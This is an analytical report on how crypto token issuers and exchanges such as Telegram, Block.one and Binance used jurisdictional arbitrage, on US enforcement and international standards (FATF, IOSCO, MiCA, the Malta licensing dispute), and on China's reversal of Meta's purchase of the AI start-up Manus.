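Telegram thought the injunction should have been limited because most of the buyers were not American. The Supreme Court had restricted the reach of US securities law in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), in which Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in the United States, alleging fraud connected with its American subsidiary. The Court held that the anti-fraud provision covered only securities listed on American exchanges and domestic transactions in other securities. The federal appeals court in New York later defined a domestic transaction as one in which the parties become irrevocably bound, or ownership passes, within the United States.

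On 27 March Telegram asked Castel to confirm that the injunction covered only contracts with American buyers, saying that 70 per cent of the contracts were with non-US persons, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. Seward & Kissel's *Preliminary Injunction Halts Telegram's $1.7 Billion Digital Token Offering* (2020) reports Telegram's argument that only $435 million of the $1.7 billion was at issue. Castel's findings slightly strengthen Telegram's case, since 136 of the 175 buyers and 75 per cent of the money came from abroad. Telegram's lawyers added that the foreign buyers had signed outside the United States, under foreign law, with a foreign seller.

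The SEC called Telegram's request an attempt to reopen an "unambiguous" decision, according to WilmerHale's *Court Sides with SEC in Blocking Distribution of Telegram's Grams* (2020). Castel (2020) refused it in a four-page order of 1 April in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc. et al*. He accepted the appeals court's definition but said Telegram had applied it to the wrong thing, because the security was the whole scheme, including the planned resale to the public. That resale would probably involve Americans, so where the first buyers had signed did not settle the question.

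Telegram offered to forbid foreign buyers from reselling to Americans and to block American addresses in its digital wallet. Castel found this unconvincing because the company had designed the blockchain to let people trade anonymously. An American could claim to live elsewhere or use another company's wallet. Telegram had also not explained how it could lawfully add restrictions to contracts signed two years earlier. Telegram had known the wording of the proposed injunction since October but had never cited *Morrison* in opposing it, so the SEC had no chance to test the safeguards with expert evidence.

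Durov objected that the ruling let American judges decide for everyone else. He compared it to the United States banning coffee and demanding that Italian coffee shops close because some American might visit (Interfax, 2020). The comparison works best against the point about anonymity. Almost any token on a public blockchain can eventually reach an American, so if that possibility were enough for jurisdiction, almost no issuer would be outside US law. The Tezos court's reliance on the location of Ethereum's computers had a similar flaw.

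The comparison fits Telegram less well, because Telegram had taken $424.5 million from 39 American buyers and planned a mass-market currency for an app that Americans could use. It also offered its safeguards only after losing. An issuer that had refused American money and restricted resales from the start would have had a better argument, though it too would have needed to explain how it could enforce those restrictions on an anonymous network.

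Castel left Telegram free to raise the defence again at trial. No trial took place, so nobody knows whether his reading of *Morrison* would have survived a full hearing or an appeal.

### What Telegram gave up

Telegram announced in May 2020 that it was abandoning the project. Durov's explanation, quoted by Kozlov, Levine and Parker of the law firm Reed Smith, was that the United States could use its control over the dollar and the global financial system against a foreign project. Telegram had no comparable power over its own banks.

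In June Telegram settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. According to the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020), it had to give up $1.224 billion, minus whatever it repaid to buyers directly. It also had to pay an $18.5 million penalty and, for three years, notify the SEC before taking part in any issue of digital assets.

The $1.224 billion that Telegram had to return under the settlement was 72 per cent of what the buyers had paid. Telegram had spent about 24 per cent of the proceeds by January 2020, partly on running the messaging app, and the contracts already required it to refund the rest if it missed the deadline. The settlement therefore recovered roughly what Telegram would have owed anyway. The $18.5 million penalty was about 1 per cent of the proceeds. Telegram lost more by giving up the token and any chance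 to keep the unspent money, which its lawyer had told the court it might pay out to the Durov brothers as dividends.

The SEC prevented the distribution it sued over, but others were still building on the same idea after the settlement. *Telegram gives up on the Telegram Open Network* (Gerard, 2020) reported that a version called Free TON launched as the company withdrew. By March 2025, a network called The Open Network was an integral part of Telegram's app, where people used it to pay for games and advertisements, and its token had a market value of more than $8 billion (Fortune, 2025).

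### Block.one's $24 million

Eleven days before it sued Telegram, the SEC announced a very different result in its case against Block.one, the company behind EOS. Block.one is registered in the Cayman Islands and had operations in Virginia and Hong Kong. From June 2017 to June 2018, it sold 900 million tokens to the public for ether in a series of auctions on its website. The tokens carried no transfer restrictions and began trading on online platforms soon after the first distribution (Regulation Tomorrow, 2019).

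The SEC acted on its usual grounds, that American investors had taken part and Block.one had neither registered the sale nor sought an exemption. The company had also been warned by the DAO Report, which came out almost a year before the sale ended. The SEC (2019) announced that Block.one had agreed to pay a civil penalty of $24 million without admitting or denying the findings. CoinDesk's *EOS Maker Block.one Settles With SEC Over Unregistered Securities Sale* (2019) put this at 0.58 per cent of the $4.1 billion raised. The company did not have to refund its buyers.

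Smaller American issuers got much harsher terms. Blockchain of Things, a New York company that had raised nearly $13 million, agreed to return funds and register its tokens, according to the SEC's *Issuer Settles Unregistered ICO Charges, Agrees to Return Funds and Register Tokens* (2019). Unikrn, a Seattle betting platform, had raised about $31 million. The SEC's *Unregistered ICO Issuer Agrees to Disable Tokens and Pay Penalty* (2020) describes a penalty of $6.1 million, substantially all of Unikrn's assets. The penalty was about 20 per cent of what Unikrn had raised, a rate that would have cost Block.one roughly $800 million.

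The SEC did not explain the difference in its announcement. It said only that a portion of the money had come from American investors, and it may have based the penalty on that portion. But if Block.one also paid 20 per cent of that portion, Americans would have contributed only about $122 million, or 3 per cent of the total. That seems low for a year-long public sale, though nobody has published the true figure.

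Whatever the reason, a founder who compared the three settlements could have concluded that an unregistered sale was cheapest if it was very large, global and already finished. Block.one's penalty was too small to give issuers much reason to exclude Americans, but the injunction against Telegram six months later gave them a much stronger reason to do so.

### Binance and its missing headquarters

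Changpeng Zhao launched Binance in China in 2017. When the Chinese authorities closed the country's cryptocurrency exchanges that September, the company moved to Japan. Japan's financial regulator warned it in March 2018 for operating without registration, and Binance announced a move to Malta the same month. In February 2020 Malta's regulator said publicly that it had not authorised the exchange. By then Zhao was describing Binance as having no headquarters.

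Operating without a declared host country went further than choosing a haven. A firm in Singapore or Malta had at least one regulator responsible for it, even if that regulator did little. If a firm declared no host country, only the countries where its customers lived could act.

The largest share of those customers came from the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. In 2019, Binance announced that it would block American customers and opened a separate American exchange, Binance.US. But it wanted to keep its American "VIP" customers, whose large trades made the exchange more attractive to others. Zhao and other executives planned to help these customers open new accounts under offshore entities and transfer their holdings to those accounts. Employees also called American VIPs and encouraged them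 to submit information suggesting they were outside the United States. Binance was helping customers move their legal seats offshore, as issuers had done during the ICO boom.

For years a customer could open a Binance account and trade with only an email address. Binance began requiring identification from all users in August 2021 but let those who had not supplied it keep trading until May 2022. It never filed a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury. Between January 2018 and May 2022 its system matched more than $898 million in trades between American users and people ordinarily resident in Iran, in violation of US sanctions.

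In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, money transmission and sanctions. Zhao had told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". None of the charges required the government to prove that a token was a security, so Binance could not use the issuers' arguments about *Howey*. *Morrison* did not help much either, because the duty to register as a money services business came from serving American customers.

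Binance agreed to forfeit about $2.51 billion and pay a fine of about $1.81 billion. The total, $4.32 billion, was about 2.7 times its profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022, which was just over $1.6 billion. An independent monitor was to check its compliance for three years. Zhao resigned as chief executive and pleaded guilty in Seattle, with a personal fine of $50 million, according to *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines*, a Bloomberg report carried by American Banker. He later served four months in prison.

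The report adds that the deal was designed to keep the company operating. This was reasonable, because closing the exchange might have trapped the money of millions of customers. But it also let Binance keep the position in the world market that its American customers had helped it win. The penalty exceeded Binance's American profits, but it may not have exceeded the total benefit of ignoring American law for five years.

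### Why the outcomes differed

| | Telegram | Block.one | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American connection | 39 buyers | Investors, and operations in Virginia | Largest group of customers |
| Stage when the US acted | Buyers had paid but had no tokens | Sale over, tokens in circulation | Six years in business |
| Money involved | $1.7 billion raised | $4.1 billion raised | More than $1.6 billion profit from US users |
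| Payment | $1.224 billion returned, $18.5 million penalty | $24 million penalty | $4.3 billion |
| Penalty relative to that money | 1 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 270 per cent |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Binance's is a share of profit and the other two are shares of gross proceeds. Binance's payment also includes forfeiture, while Telegram's 1 per cent excludes the refund.

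Timing explains much of Telegram's outcome. Telegram still controlled all the Grams, so a single order could stop their distribution. Buyers were already trading the tokens Block.one had sold, and no American court could have recalled the tokens. The SEC could still have demanded the proceeds, but deciding whom to refund would have been hard, because some early buyers had sold at a profit and the people left with losses had bought from them on exchanges.

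It is less clear how much the reach of American authorities explains the different outcomes. Block.one was the easiest of the three to reach because it had an operation in Virginia, yet it paid the least relative to its proceeds. The SEC needed some hold over the company to take any action, but it then decided how much to ask for.

The currency each company raised may also have mattered. Block.one had collected ether, which it could hold without a bank, whereas Telegram had taken dollars and euros, and Durov's complaint about the dollar suggests that this difference affected Telegram. Telegram's American buyers gave the SEC further leverage. Many were investment firms that regularly dealt with US regulators, and after Castel had classed them as underwriters, reselling Grams without registration would have put them at legal risk too.

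Where a founder travels can matter as much as where the company is based. Zhao had to appear in an American court even though Binance had avoided basing itself in any country. In August 2024 the French authorities arrested Durov near Paris in an investigation into criminal activity on Telegram, and did not let him return to Dubai for several months. The case did not involve tokens, but it shows that a country can act against a visiting founder even if his app only has users there.

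### Exchanges and advertising platforms

Regulators could also act indirectly, through the exchanges. The law firm Freshfields noted that Telegram had told its buyers to expect Grams on the major cryptocurrency exchanges. The resale profits depended on those listings. According to Gerard, a persistent critic of the industry, Telegram planned to use its American investors' influence to get American exchanges to accept the token. An American exchange that listed Grams after the injunction would have risked legal action itself.

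Exchanges sometimes acted before any court had ruled. The SEC sued Ripple, the San Francisco company associated with the token XRP, in December 2020. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, suspended trading in XRP the following month and resumed it in July 2023, after a federal judge found that Ripple's sales to the public on exchanges were not sales of securities. An unproven allegation had kept the token off the exchange for two and a half years. Gatekeepers are therefore a powerful but dangerous tool for regulators, because an exchange has far less reason than the issuer to contest a weak claim.

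Advertising platforms cut off another route to buyers. Facebook banned advertisements for ICOs and cryptocurrencies in January 2018. Google announced a similar ban in March, effective from June, and Twitter followed. The companies acted on their own initiative, largely because of misleading advertisements, and more quickly than any regulator could have imposed a worldwide rule. The bans applied equally to issuers in the Cayman Islands and California.

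It is hard to establish how much the bans reduced sales. They came just after the price of Bitcoin began to fall. Fundraising stayed high in the first half of 2018, though the EOS and Telegram sales account for much of that. Issuers also had other ways to reach buyers. Castel cited a description of Telegram as the cryptocurrency world's preferred messaging app, and an issuer could run a group there without buying advertisements. Facebook relaxed its policy in June 2018 for pre-approved cryptocurrency businesses but kept its ban on ICO advertisements.

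Pressure on gatekeepers is much less effective when one large gatekeeper ignores it. If Coinbase removed a token, holders could trade it on an exchange that asked only for an email address, as Binance did until 2021. So regulators who wanted American exchanges to keep out unregistered tokens also needed a way to deal with exchanges abroad.

### The change of policy since 2025

The SEC had opened its own case against Binance in June 2023, alleging that it ran an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency and had sold unregistered securities, according to Willkie's *SEC drops civil enforcement action against cryptocurrency exchange Binance* (2025). After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the SEC paused the case, as Weiss's *SEC puts Binance lawsuit on ice, citing new crypto task force* (2025) reported in February 2025. On 29 May the SEC (2025) dismissed the suit, saying it did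 so in its discretion and "as a policy matter". The dismissal was with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again, even under new leadership. Trump pardoned Zhao that October.

In March 2026 the SEC also issued an interpretation that took several kinds of token outside the definition of a security, and in August it proposed a set of exemptions for issuers called Regulation Crypto Assets. According to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), one exemption would cover offerings of up to $5 million over four years and another offerings of up to $75 million. Excluding EOS and Telegram, the average completed ICO in 2018 raised about $12 million, so a typical issuer of the boom could have stayed under the higher limit, though Tezos, Telegram and Block.one raised more than that.

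Token sales have been returning to the United States. In November 2025 Coinbase opened a platform on which ordinary Americans could buy newly issued tokens, beginning with those of the blockchain project Monad. The founders who told Reuters in 2017 that they had to sell from the Cayman Islands or the Seychelles would have much less reason to do so now. The United States has reduced jurisdictional arbitrage by relaxing the strict rules that founders had been avoiding, which leaves less difference between American and offshore rules to exploit.

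There is a reasonable case for the change. Issuers had complained for years that they learned the law only when the SEC sued someone, and a written exemption with a money limit is easier to follow than the Supreme Court's 1946 Howey judgment. Zhou and Kim found that countries with ICO rules attracted better projects, which suggests that the United States may gain from having some. Any gain depends on whether issuers must still disclose enough for buyers to judge a project.

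Foreign institutions had relied on the old policy. Swiss banks closed issuers' accounts partly because they feared the SEC, and exchanges abroad blocked Americans for the same reason. The SEC had created that risk and could remove it without consulting them. Laws that apply based on where the customer is, including the EU AI Act, likewise depend on an authority that is willing to keep enforcing them.

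Enforcement by other bodies was harder to undo. Binance pleaded guilty to financial-crime charges brought by the Justice Department, so the SEC's withdrawal did not affect the plea. Zhao's pardon did not cover the company. Buyers can also still sue issuers under the *Howey* test. The Tezos contributors did so but recovered little.

State regulators are another possible substitute, but the August proposal would pre-empt some of their authority. Alois (2026) reported in *Regulation Crypto Assets* that the SEC announced the proposal without the usual open meeting. Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Leaves States, Platforms Guessing* notes that the limits on the states are among the proposal's most disputed parts. If the SEC adopts the rules in that form and later loses interest in enforcing them, American buyers will have fewer authorities to turn to than they had in 2017.

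## International standards after the boom

The SEC dropped its case against Binance without having to consult any other government. Rules agreed by several countries are harder for any one of them to abandon, and firms gain less by moving between those countries. After the boom, regulators worked together through bodies with different powers. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are market regulators, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote recommendations that countries were free to ignore. FATF set anti-money-laundering standards and publicly named countries that fell short. The EU passed a law, MiCA, that applies directly in all 27 member states.

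### Recommendations that bind nobody

IOSCO published 18 recommendations on investor protection and fair markets in 2023. The FSB finished its framework that July, at the request of the G20 governments. One part covers crypto businesses and the other covers global stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Both organisations followed the principle "same activity, same risk, same regulation", so a crypto exchange should face roughly the same rules as a stock exchange.

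The FSB's members agree to let one another review their progress, but countries that lag face no penalty. In October 2025 both organisations published reviews, and the FSB's grouped jurisdictions by how far they had progressed.

| Stage in August 2025 | Crypto businesses | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Partial rules | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Framework proposed | 4 | 4 |
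| Framework finished | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 29 |

About 39 per cent of the jurisdictions counted had finished their rules for crypto businesses, and 17 per cent had finished their rules for stablecoins. The first figure would rise to 69 per cent if the EU's 27 members were counted separately instead of as one jurisdiction. China and Saudi Arabia are in the bottom group even though they ban crypto businesses. The crypto business figure also leaves out the United States, whose policy had changed more that year than any other country's.

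The FSB found that even many finished frameworks did not fully cover crypto lending or margin trading (trading with borrowed money), and that supervision lagged behind legislation. It did not assess whether the rules worked.

Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, who chaired the review, called progress "incomplete, uneven and inconsistent" and repeated its warning about arbitrage (FSB, 2025). Cooperation was also weak. Regulators shared information when licensing or investigating a firm, but rarely for routine supervision. The obstacles were secrecy laws, conflicting definitions of a crypto-asset, and the division of responsibility among several agencies in one country.

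IOSCO was more positive than the FSB. According to Regulation Tomorrow, IOSCO reported significant progress and found that most members had ways to cooperate across borders, though some struggled to use them. The two assessments are compatible because market regulators had long exchanged information in enforcement cases, and the FSB's complaint was mainly about other kinds of cooperation.

### FATF's crypto standard and the travel rule

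In October 2018 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) amended Recommendation 15 to cover crypto businesses, and in June 2019 it adopted detailed requirements. Under these requirements, a country must license or register the crypto businesses created or located there, supervise them and punish those that operate without permission. It may instead ban crypto businesses, provided it enforces the ban.

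The FATF standard applies to the intermediaries of the ICO boom more than to the issuers. It covers firms that exchange, transfer or store tokens for customers, and firms that provide financial services for an issuer's sale. An issuer that only sells its own tokens can fall outside it.

The Financial Action Task Force's most demanding requirement for crypto exchanges is the travel rule, which it adapted from the rules for bank transfers. When a customer of an exchange in Seoul sends ether to someone with an account at an exchange in Singapore, the Seoul exchange must collect identifying information about both people and pass it on immediately, and the Singapore exchange must obtain and keep it. The rule works only if both exchanges comply. A receiving exchange in a country without the rule has no duty to request the information or act on it, so a single such country can weaken the system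 for everyone else.

By 2026, 91 jurisdictions had passed a travel rule law, but 55 of them had not yet taken any supervisory action to enforce it, according to FATF (2026). FATF reports that 83 per cent of the jurisdictions that answered the question had passed a law, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. Part of that increase came from a fall in the number of respondents, from 117 to 109, while the number with a law rose from 85 to 91. Those 91 make up 44 per cent of the 205 members of FATF's worldwide network, although some of the others ban crypto businesses and have no need for the rule.

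### Three small states on the grey list

FATF and its regional partners conduct mutual evaluations, in which officials from other countries assess a country's laws and how well they work in practice. A country with poor results gets about a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, FATF cannot fine it but can put it on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list, with an action plan.

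FATF asks governments to take a grey-listing into account, but it does not tell banks to stop dealing with listed countries. Banks tend to respond by asking more questions and processing payments more slowly. The EU keeps its own list of high-risk countries and requires extra checks on customers from them. It added the Cayman Islands in 2022 and Gibraltar in 2023. It could not add Malta, because the list covers only countries outside the EU.

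All three were on the grey list at some point between 2021 and 2024.

| | On the grey list | What FATF's action plan asked for | Rating on crypto rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | February 2021 to October 2023 | Penalties for firms that broke the rules or filed false ownership information, and more money-laundering prosecutions | Largely compliant (2021) |
| Malta | June 2021 to June 2022 | Accurate information on who owned companies, and better use of financial intelligence against tax evasion | Largely compliant (2021) |
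| Gibraltar | June 2022 to February 2024 | Penalties for breaches by non-bank financial firms and professionals, and more confiscation of criminal assets | Largely compliant (2021) |

Crypto was not a stated reason for any of the listings. Gibraltar's plan comes closest because it covers non-bank financial firms, which could include the territory's licensed exchanges, but it does not mention exchanges. The ratings in the last column also suggest that crypto was not the reason, since all three did well on FATF's crypto standard in 2021.

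The grey list may still have affected crypto policy indirectly. A listing raises costs for a country's whole financial sector, which in the Cayman Islands includes an investment fund industry worth far more than its token registrations. A government in that position has good reason not to risk a bad evaluation for a few issuers. Malta and Gibraltar are weak evidence for this because both had written crypto laws before FATF's standard existed, but the Caribbean is better evidence. Issuers had gone there because the territories had few rules for token sales, yet the Cayman Islands had a largely compliant regime for crypto businesses by 2021 and the British Virgin Islands had one by 2024.

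### Laws on paper

FATF had rated 149 jurisdictions on its crypto standard by April 2026. One was compliant, 51 were largely compliant, 64 were partially compliant and 33 were non-compliant. Compliant and largely compliant jurisdictions made up 35 per cent of the total, up from 30 per cent a year earlier.

The jurisdictions that hosted the ICO boom have much better compliance ratings than average. Of the top ten in PwC's 2018 ranking by money raised, eight are now largely compliant and two, Hong Kong and Lithuania, are partially compliant. The Seychelles, which Leverj chose because it had made no negative statements about crypto, is also largely compliant. Australia and Denmark, which are not generally considered havens, have lower ratings than the Cayman Islands.

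These ratings mostly show whether a country has the right laws and powers. The British Virgin Islands told FATF that it had taken no enforcement action against a crypto business. The only fully compliant jurisdiction is the Bahamas, which received that rating in 2022. FTX, an exchange headquartered there, collapsed that November with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. FATF's standard is about money laundering and was not meant to protect customers from the exchange itself, so a haven can comply with it and still have a fraudulent exchange.

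Bans on crypto businesses have spread too. In 2023, 11 per cent of the jurisdictions that answered FATF's survey had a full or partial ban, rising to 23 per cent by 2026. FATF doubts that many of these jurisdictions can enforce a ban. The case of the Korean companies that sold tokens at home through foreign foundations supports that doubt.

### Firms that serve customers from abroad

Under FATF's minimum requirement, a country has to license only the firms created or located there. An exchange registered in a country with weak supervision can still recruit customers in other countries. FATF found that some offshore firms did so by advising customers to disguise their location or give false information, as Binance had done with its large American clients. Others posed as ordinary customers and opened accounts at licensed exchanges to reach the regulated market without a licence.

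Some countries therefore go beyond the minimum with buyer-country enforcement, requiring a licence from any firm that actively serves their residents. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers (oVASPs)* (2026) reports that 46 per cent of jurisdictions had adopted this approach. In FATF's later survey, 43 of 114 jurisdictions (38 per cent) said they required licences from at least some foreign firms. Singapore closed the same gap from the seller's side in 2025, when it began requiring licences from Singapore firms with only foreign customers.

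A buyer country can do little to a foreign firm directly, so it usually works through gatekeepers. Regulators have issued public warnings, had apps removed from app stores, and cut firms off from domestic banks and payment companies. They can also ask the host country for help. In one case that FATF describes, regulators in the Cayman Islands and Abu Dhabi worked together, found unlicensed activity and poor governance in a group operating in both, and cancelled a registration.

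### One licence for the EU

MiCA goes furthest because it combines common rules with a common market. A crypto business licensed in one EU member state can serve customers in all 27, an arrangement known as passporting. To get a licence, it must have a registered office in a member state where it does at least part of its business, management based in the EU and at least one director who lives there.

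MiCA also requires issuers who offer tokens to the public to publish a white paper with prescribed contents, including who is behind the offer, and to send it to a regulator first. Small offers and offers only to professional investors are exempt. An issuer of ordinary tokens does not need to be based in the EU, so a Cayman company can sell to Europeans if it follows these rules. In 2017, its choice of country would have determined which disclosure rules applied, if any.

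Under MiCA, a foreign exchange or other service provider without an EU licence may serve an EU customer only if the customer approached it entirely on their own initiative. A firm that uses advertising, sponsorship or paid influencers to target Europeans does not qualify, and a clause stating that the customer made the first approach does not help if it is untrue. The firm also may not market new kinds of token or service to a customer who did approach it. The Tezos foundation relied on terms that its buyers had probably never seen, and MiCA does not let a foreign exchange do something similar.

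MiCA has applied to crypto businesses since 30 December 2024, but firms already operating lawfully under national rules could continue without a licence for up to 18 months. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this period ended on 30 June 2026, and member states could shorten it. A firm's deadline therefore depended on its country, so the single rulebook did not apply uniformly at first.

### The dispute over Malta's licences

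In 2017, BaFin dismissed "hopping" between EU countries as largely futile. MiCA later gave firms a new reason to do it. Its rules are the same across the EU, but national regulators apply them, and a licence from the quickest regulator gives a firm the same access to the EU market as one from the most thorough.

MiCA also changed Malta's position. Few firms wanted the 2018 Maltese licence, which gave no automatic access to the rest of the EU. A MiCA licence from Malta gives access to a market of about 450 million people. Malta now supervises several crypto firms, including the large exchanges Crypto.com and Gemini. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior regulatory official who wondered how such a small country could approve so many licences so quickly while still checking applicants properly.

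The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, had already begun a peer review of Malta that April. It examined how the MFSA had licensed and supervised one unnamed crypto business. ESMA published the results on 10 July (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). Malta fully met expectations on staff and resources and largely met them on supervision. It only partially met them on licensing because some "material issues" were unresolved when the MFSA granted the licence, according to BusinessNow.mt. ESMA concluded that the licensing process "should have been more thorough" (quoted in CoinGeek).

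The MFSA replied that Malta was largely meeting expectations, and pointed to its seven years of experience under the 2018 law. Experience could explain some of the speed, since the MFSA already knew the firms it had licensed under that law. ESMA's findings show that Malta granted at least one EU-wide licence before it had finished its checks. But ESMA examined only one licence, so its findings cannot show that Malta was more lenient than France or Germany would have been.

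On 15 September 2025, the French, Italian and Austrian regulators published a joint paper that said member states were applying MiCA inconsistently and asked for ESMA to supervise significant crypto businesses directly (AMF, FMA and Consob). MiCA only required national regulators to report to ESMA. The Italian regulator criticised "major differences" in how national authorities supervised the market (Agence Europe, *Crypto-assets*). Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, head of the French regulator, was concerned that firms were looking for countries with looser standards, and France threatened to block firms licensed elsewhere (CryptoSlate, *France moves to block crypto firms*).

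The three regulators had an interest in the matter, since they lose influence when firms get licensed elsewhere, and ESMA is based in Paris. But their complaint follows from how passporting works. A French customer of a Maltese-licensed exchange depends on the MFSA, and French regulators can step in only in limited circumstances. MiCA strengthened enforcement by the buyer's country against firms outside the EU, but within the EU it largely replaced such enforcement with supervision by the country that licensed the firm.

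### Moving supervision to ESMA

On 4 December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving supervision of all crypto businesses from national regulators to ESMA, as part of a larger capital markets package. The European Central Bank supported the transfer for all firms. By April 2026 Malta, which would lose direct oversight of its best-known licence holders, had been openly fighting the plan for months, according to Bloomberg Government's *‘Blockchain Island’ Faces Off Against EU Over Crypto Regulation* (2026).

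Malta had some support. PwC Legal notes that the lower houses of the Czech and Italian parliaments formally objected that the package went beyond what the EU should decide centrally. Italy's regulator and lower house therefore took different positions.

At a meeting in May 2026, a broad majority of governments favoured a compromise in which ESMA would supervise only significant crypto businesses (Council of the EU, *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package*, 2026). Ministers had yet to define "significant". The Council agreed its position on the market integration and supervision package in October. In December the European Parliament's economic committee also backed ESMA supervision of significant firms when it approved the main regulation by 38 votes to 8 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes*,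 2026). The Council and the Parliament still have to agree on a final text.

The compromise would cover the cases that matter most to customers, because a large exchange has users in many countries. It would do little for Malta, because the country's best-known firms are the most likely to cross any threshold. Smaller firms could still choose their regulator, and a firm could grow large under a lenient regulator before ESMA took over.

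### How late the rules came

The table counts from September 2017, when China and South Korea imposed their bans.

| Measure | Date | Delay | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF amends Recommendation 15 | October 2018 | 1 year 1 month | Standard, backed by evaluations and public listing |
| FATF adopts detailed requirements | June 2019 | 1 year 9 months | The same |
| IOSCO and FSB recommendations | 2023 | About 6 years | Voluntary |
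| MiCA applies to crypto businesses | December 2024 | 7 years 3 months | EU law |
| MiCA's transitional period ends | June 2026 | 8 years 9 months | EU law |
| ESMA supervises crypto businesses directly | Not yet law | More than 9 years | EU law, if adopted |

Malta and Gibraltar each wrote a law within about a year of the boom, but only for their own territory. The Commission did not propose MiCA until September 2020, and the regulation began applying to crypto businesses more than four years later.

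ICO fundraising had already collapsed by the second half of 2019. FATF had adopted its detailed requirements too recently for them to have caused the fall, because countries still had to turn them into law. International coordination therefore cannot be credited with ending the ICO boom or with limiting arbitrage while it lasted.

The work on international standards may still have been worthwhile. Trading continued after issuers stopped selling, and crypto-assets were worth about $4 trillion in August 2025. Binance and Terraform Labs did their damage between 2018 and 2022, before many countries had put FATF's standard into practice, and faster adoption might have limited it. Token sales are also returning, and an issuer that wants European buyers in 2026 has to publish a proper white paper wherever it is registered. People who bought tokens in 2017 did not have this protection, and the new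 rules do not help them recover their money.

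## Manus: an AI company that moved from China to Singapore

Most token issuers moved their registration but left their staff at home. Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks such as research with little human help, moved its headquarters and much of its team from China to Singapore in 2025. It then sold itself to the American company Meta, but China still reversed the sale.

### From Beijing to Singapore

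Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus, in 2022. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus came out in March 2025 and quickly became popular in China and Silicon Valley. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reported that the next month Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued the company at $500 million. In July the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China.

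Manus had more reason to escape strict American rules than any others. Gordon (2026) notes in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies, and that the US Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's investment in Manus. A Singaporean company might also find it easier to obtain advanced Nvidia processors, which the United States restricts for Chinese buyers. Manus had no foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build products), so it needed access to other developers' models. Foreigners controlled the investment, processors and models, and being based in China made them harder to get.

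Singapore suited this purpose. Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026) lists its low taxes, the 10 per cent US tariff on its goods, and its good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore took in Manus in the same summer that it was turning away token firms with only foreign customers. Other Chinese companies had already tried the move, with poor results. TikTok set up an international headquarters there and still faced a US ban, and the fashion retailer Shein became a Singaporean company before a planned New York listing that has not happened.

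Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, which implies that part of the business had stayed there after July.

### The inquiry, the exit bans and the order

China responded within ten days. On 8 January 2026, commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the ministry and other departments would check whether the deal complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. These laws concern what left China, so none of them depends on where Manus was registered when Meta bought it.

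In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing to question them about possible breaches of investment rules. Both lived in Singapore. After the meetings the authorities told them they could not leave China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). Gordon notes that Beijing routinely does this to people it may investigate. China needed no help from Singapore because the two founders had come to Beijing. If they had stayed away, the authorities would have had to act against a foreign company whose leaders they could not reach.

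On 27 April the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). By then the deal was four months old, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money, so it was unclear how anyone could undo the purchase.

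### How the parties undid the sale

Meta began by barring Manus staff from its internal data at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete any data they had generated since 29 December, the day of the purchase. It said this was to meet regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world", without naming any.

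The shares were easier to deal with, because Manus's early backers included some of China's richest investors. In June The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund were preparing to buy the company back for $2 billion. Regulators indicated that they would leave Manus alone once it had separated from Meta, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 in *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. In mid-August RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026) reported that the buyback still needed final approval from regulators led by the NDRC. By then Xiao had already told staff to expect a return to Singapore soon.

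Manus was operating independently under its founders by early September. On 8 October it announced more than $500 million in new funding, led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) quotes a person close to the deal as saying that Tencent, HSG and others had repaid Meta, that the $500 million was additional money, and that Chinese investors now dominated the company's ownership. The authorities had also lifted the exit bans. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September for the launch of a new version of the product, about six months after he was summoned to Beijing.

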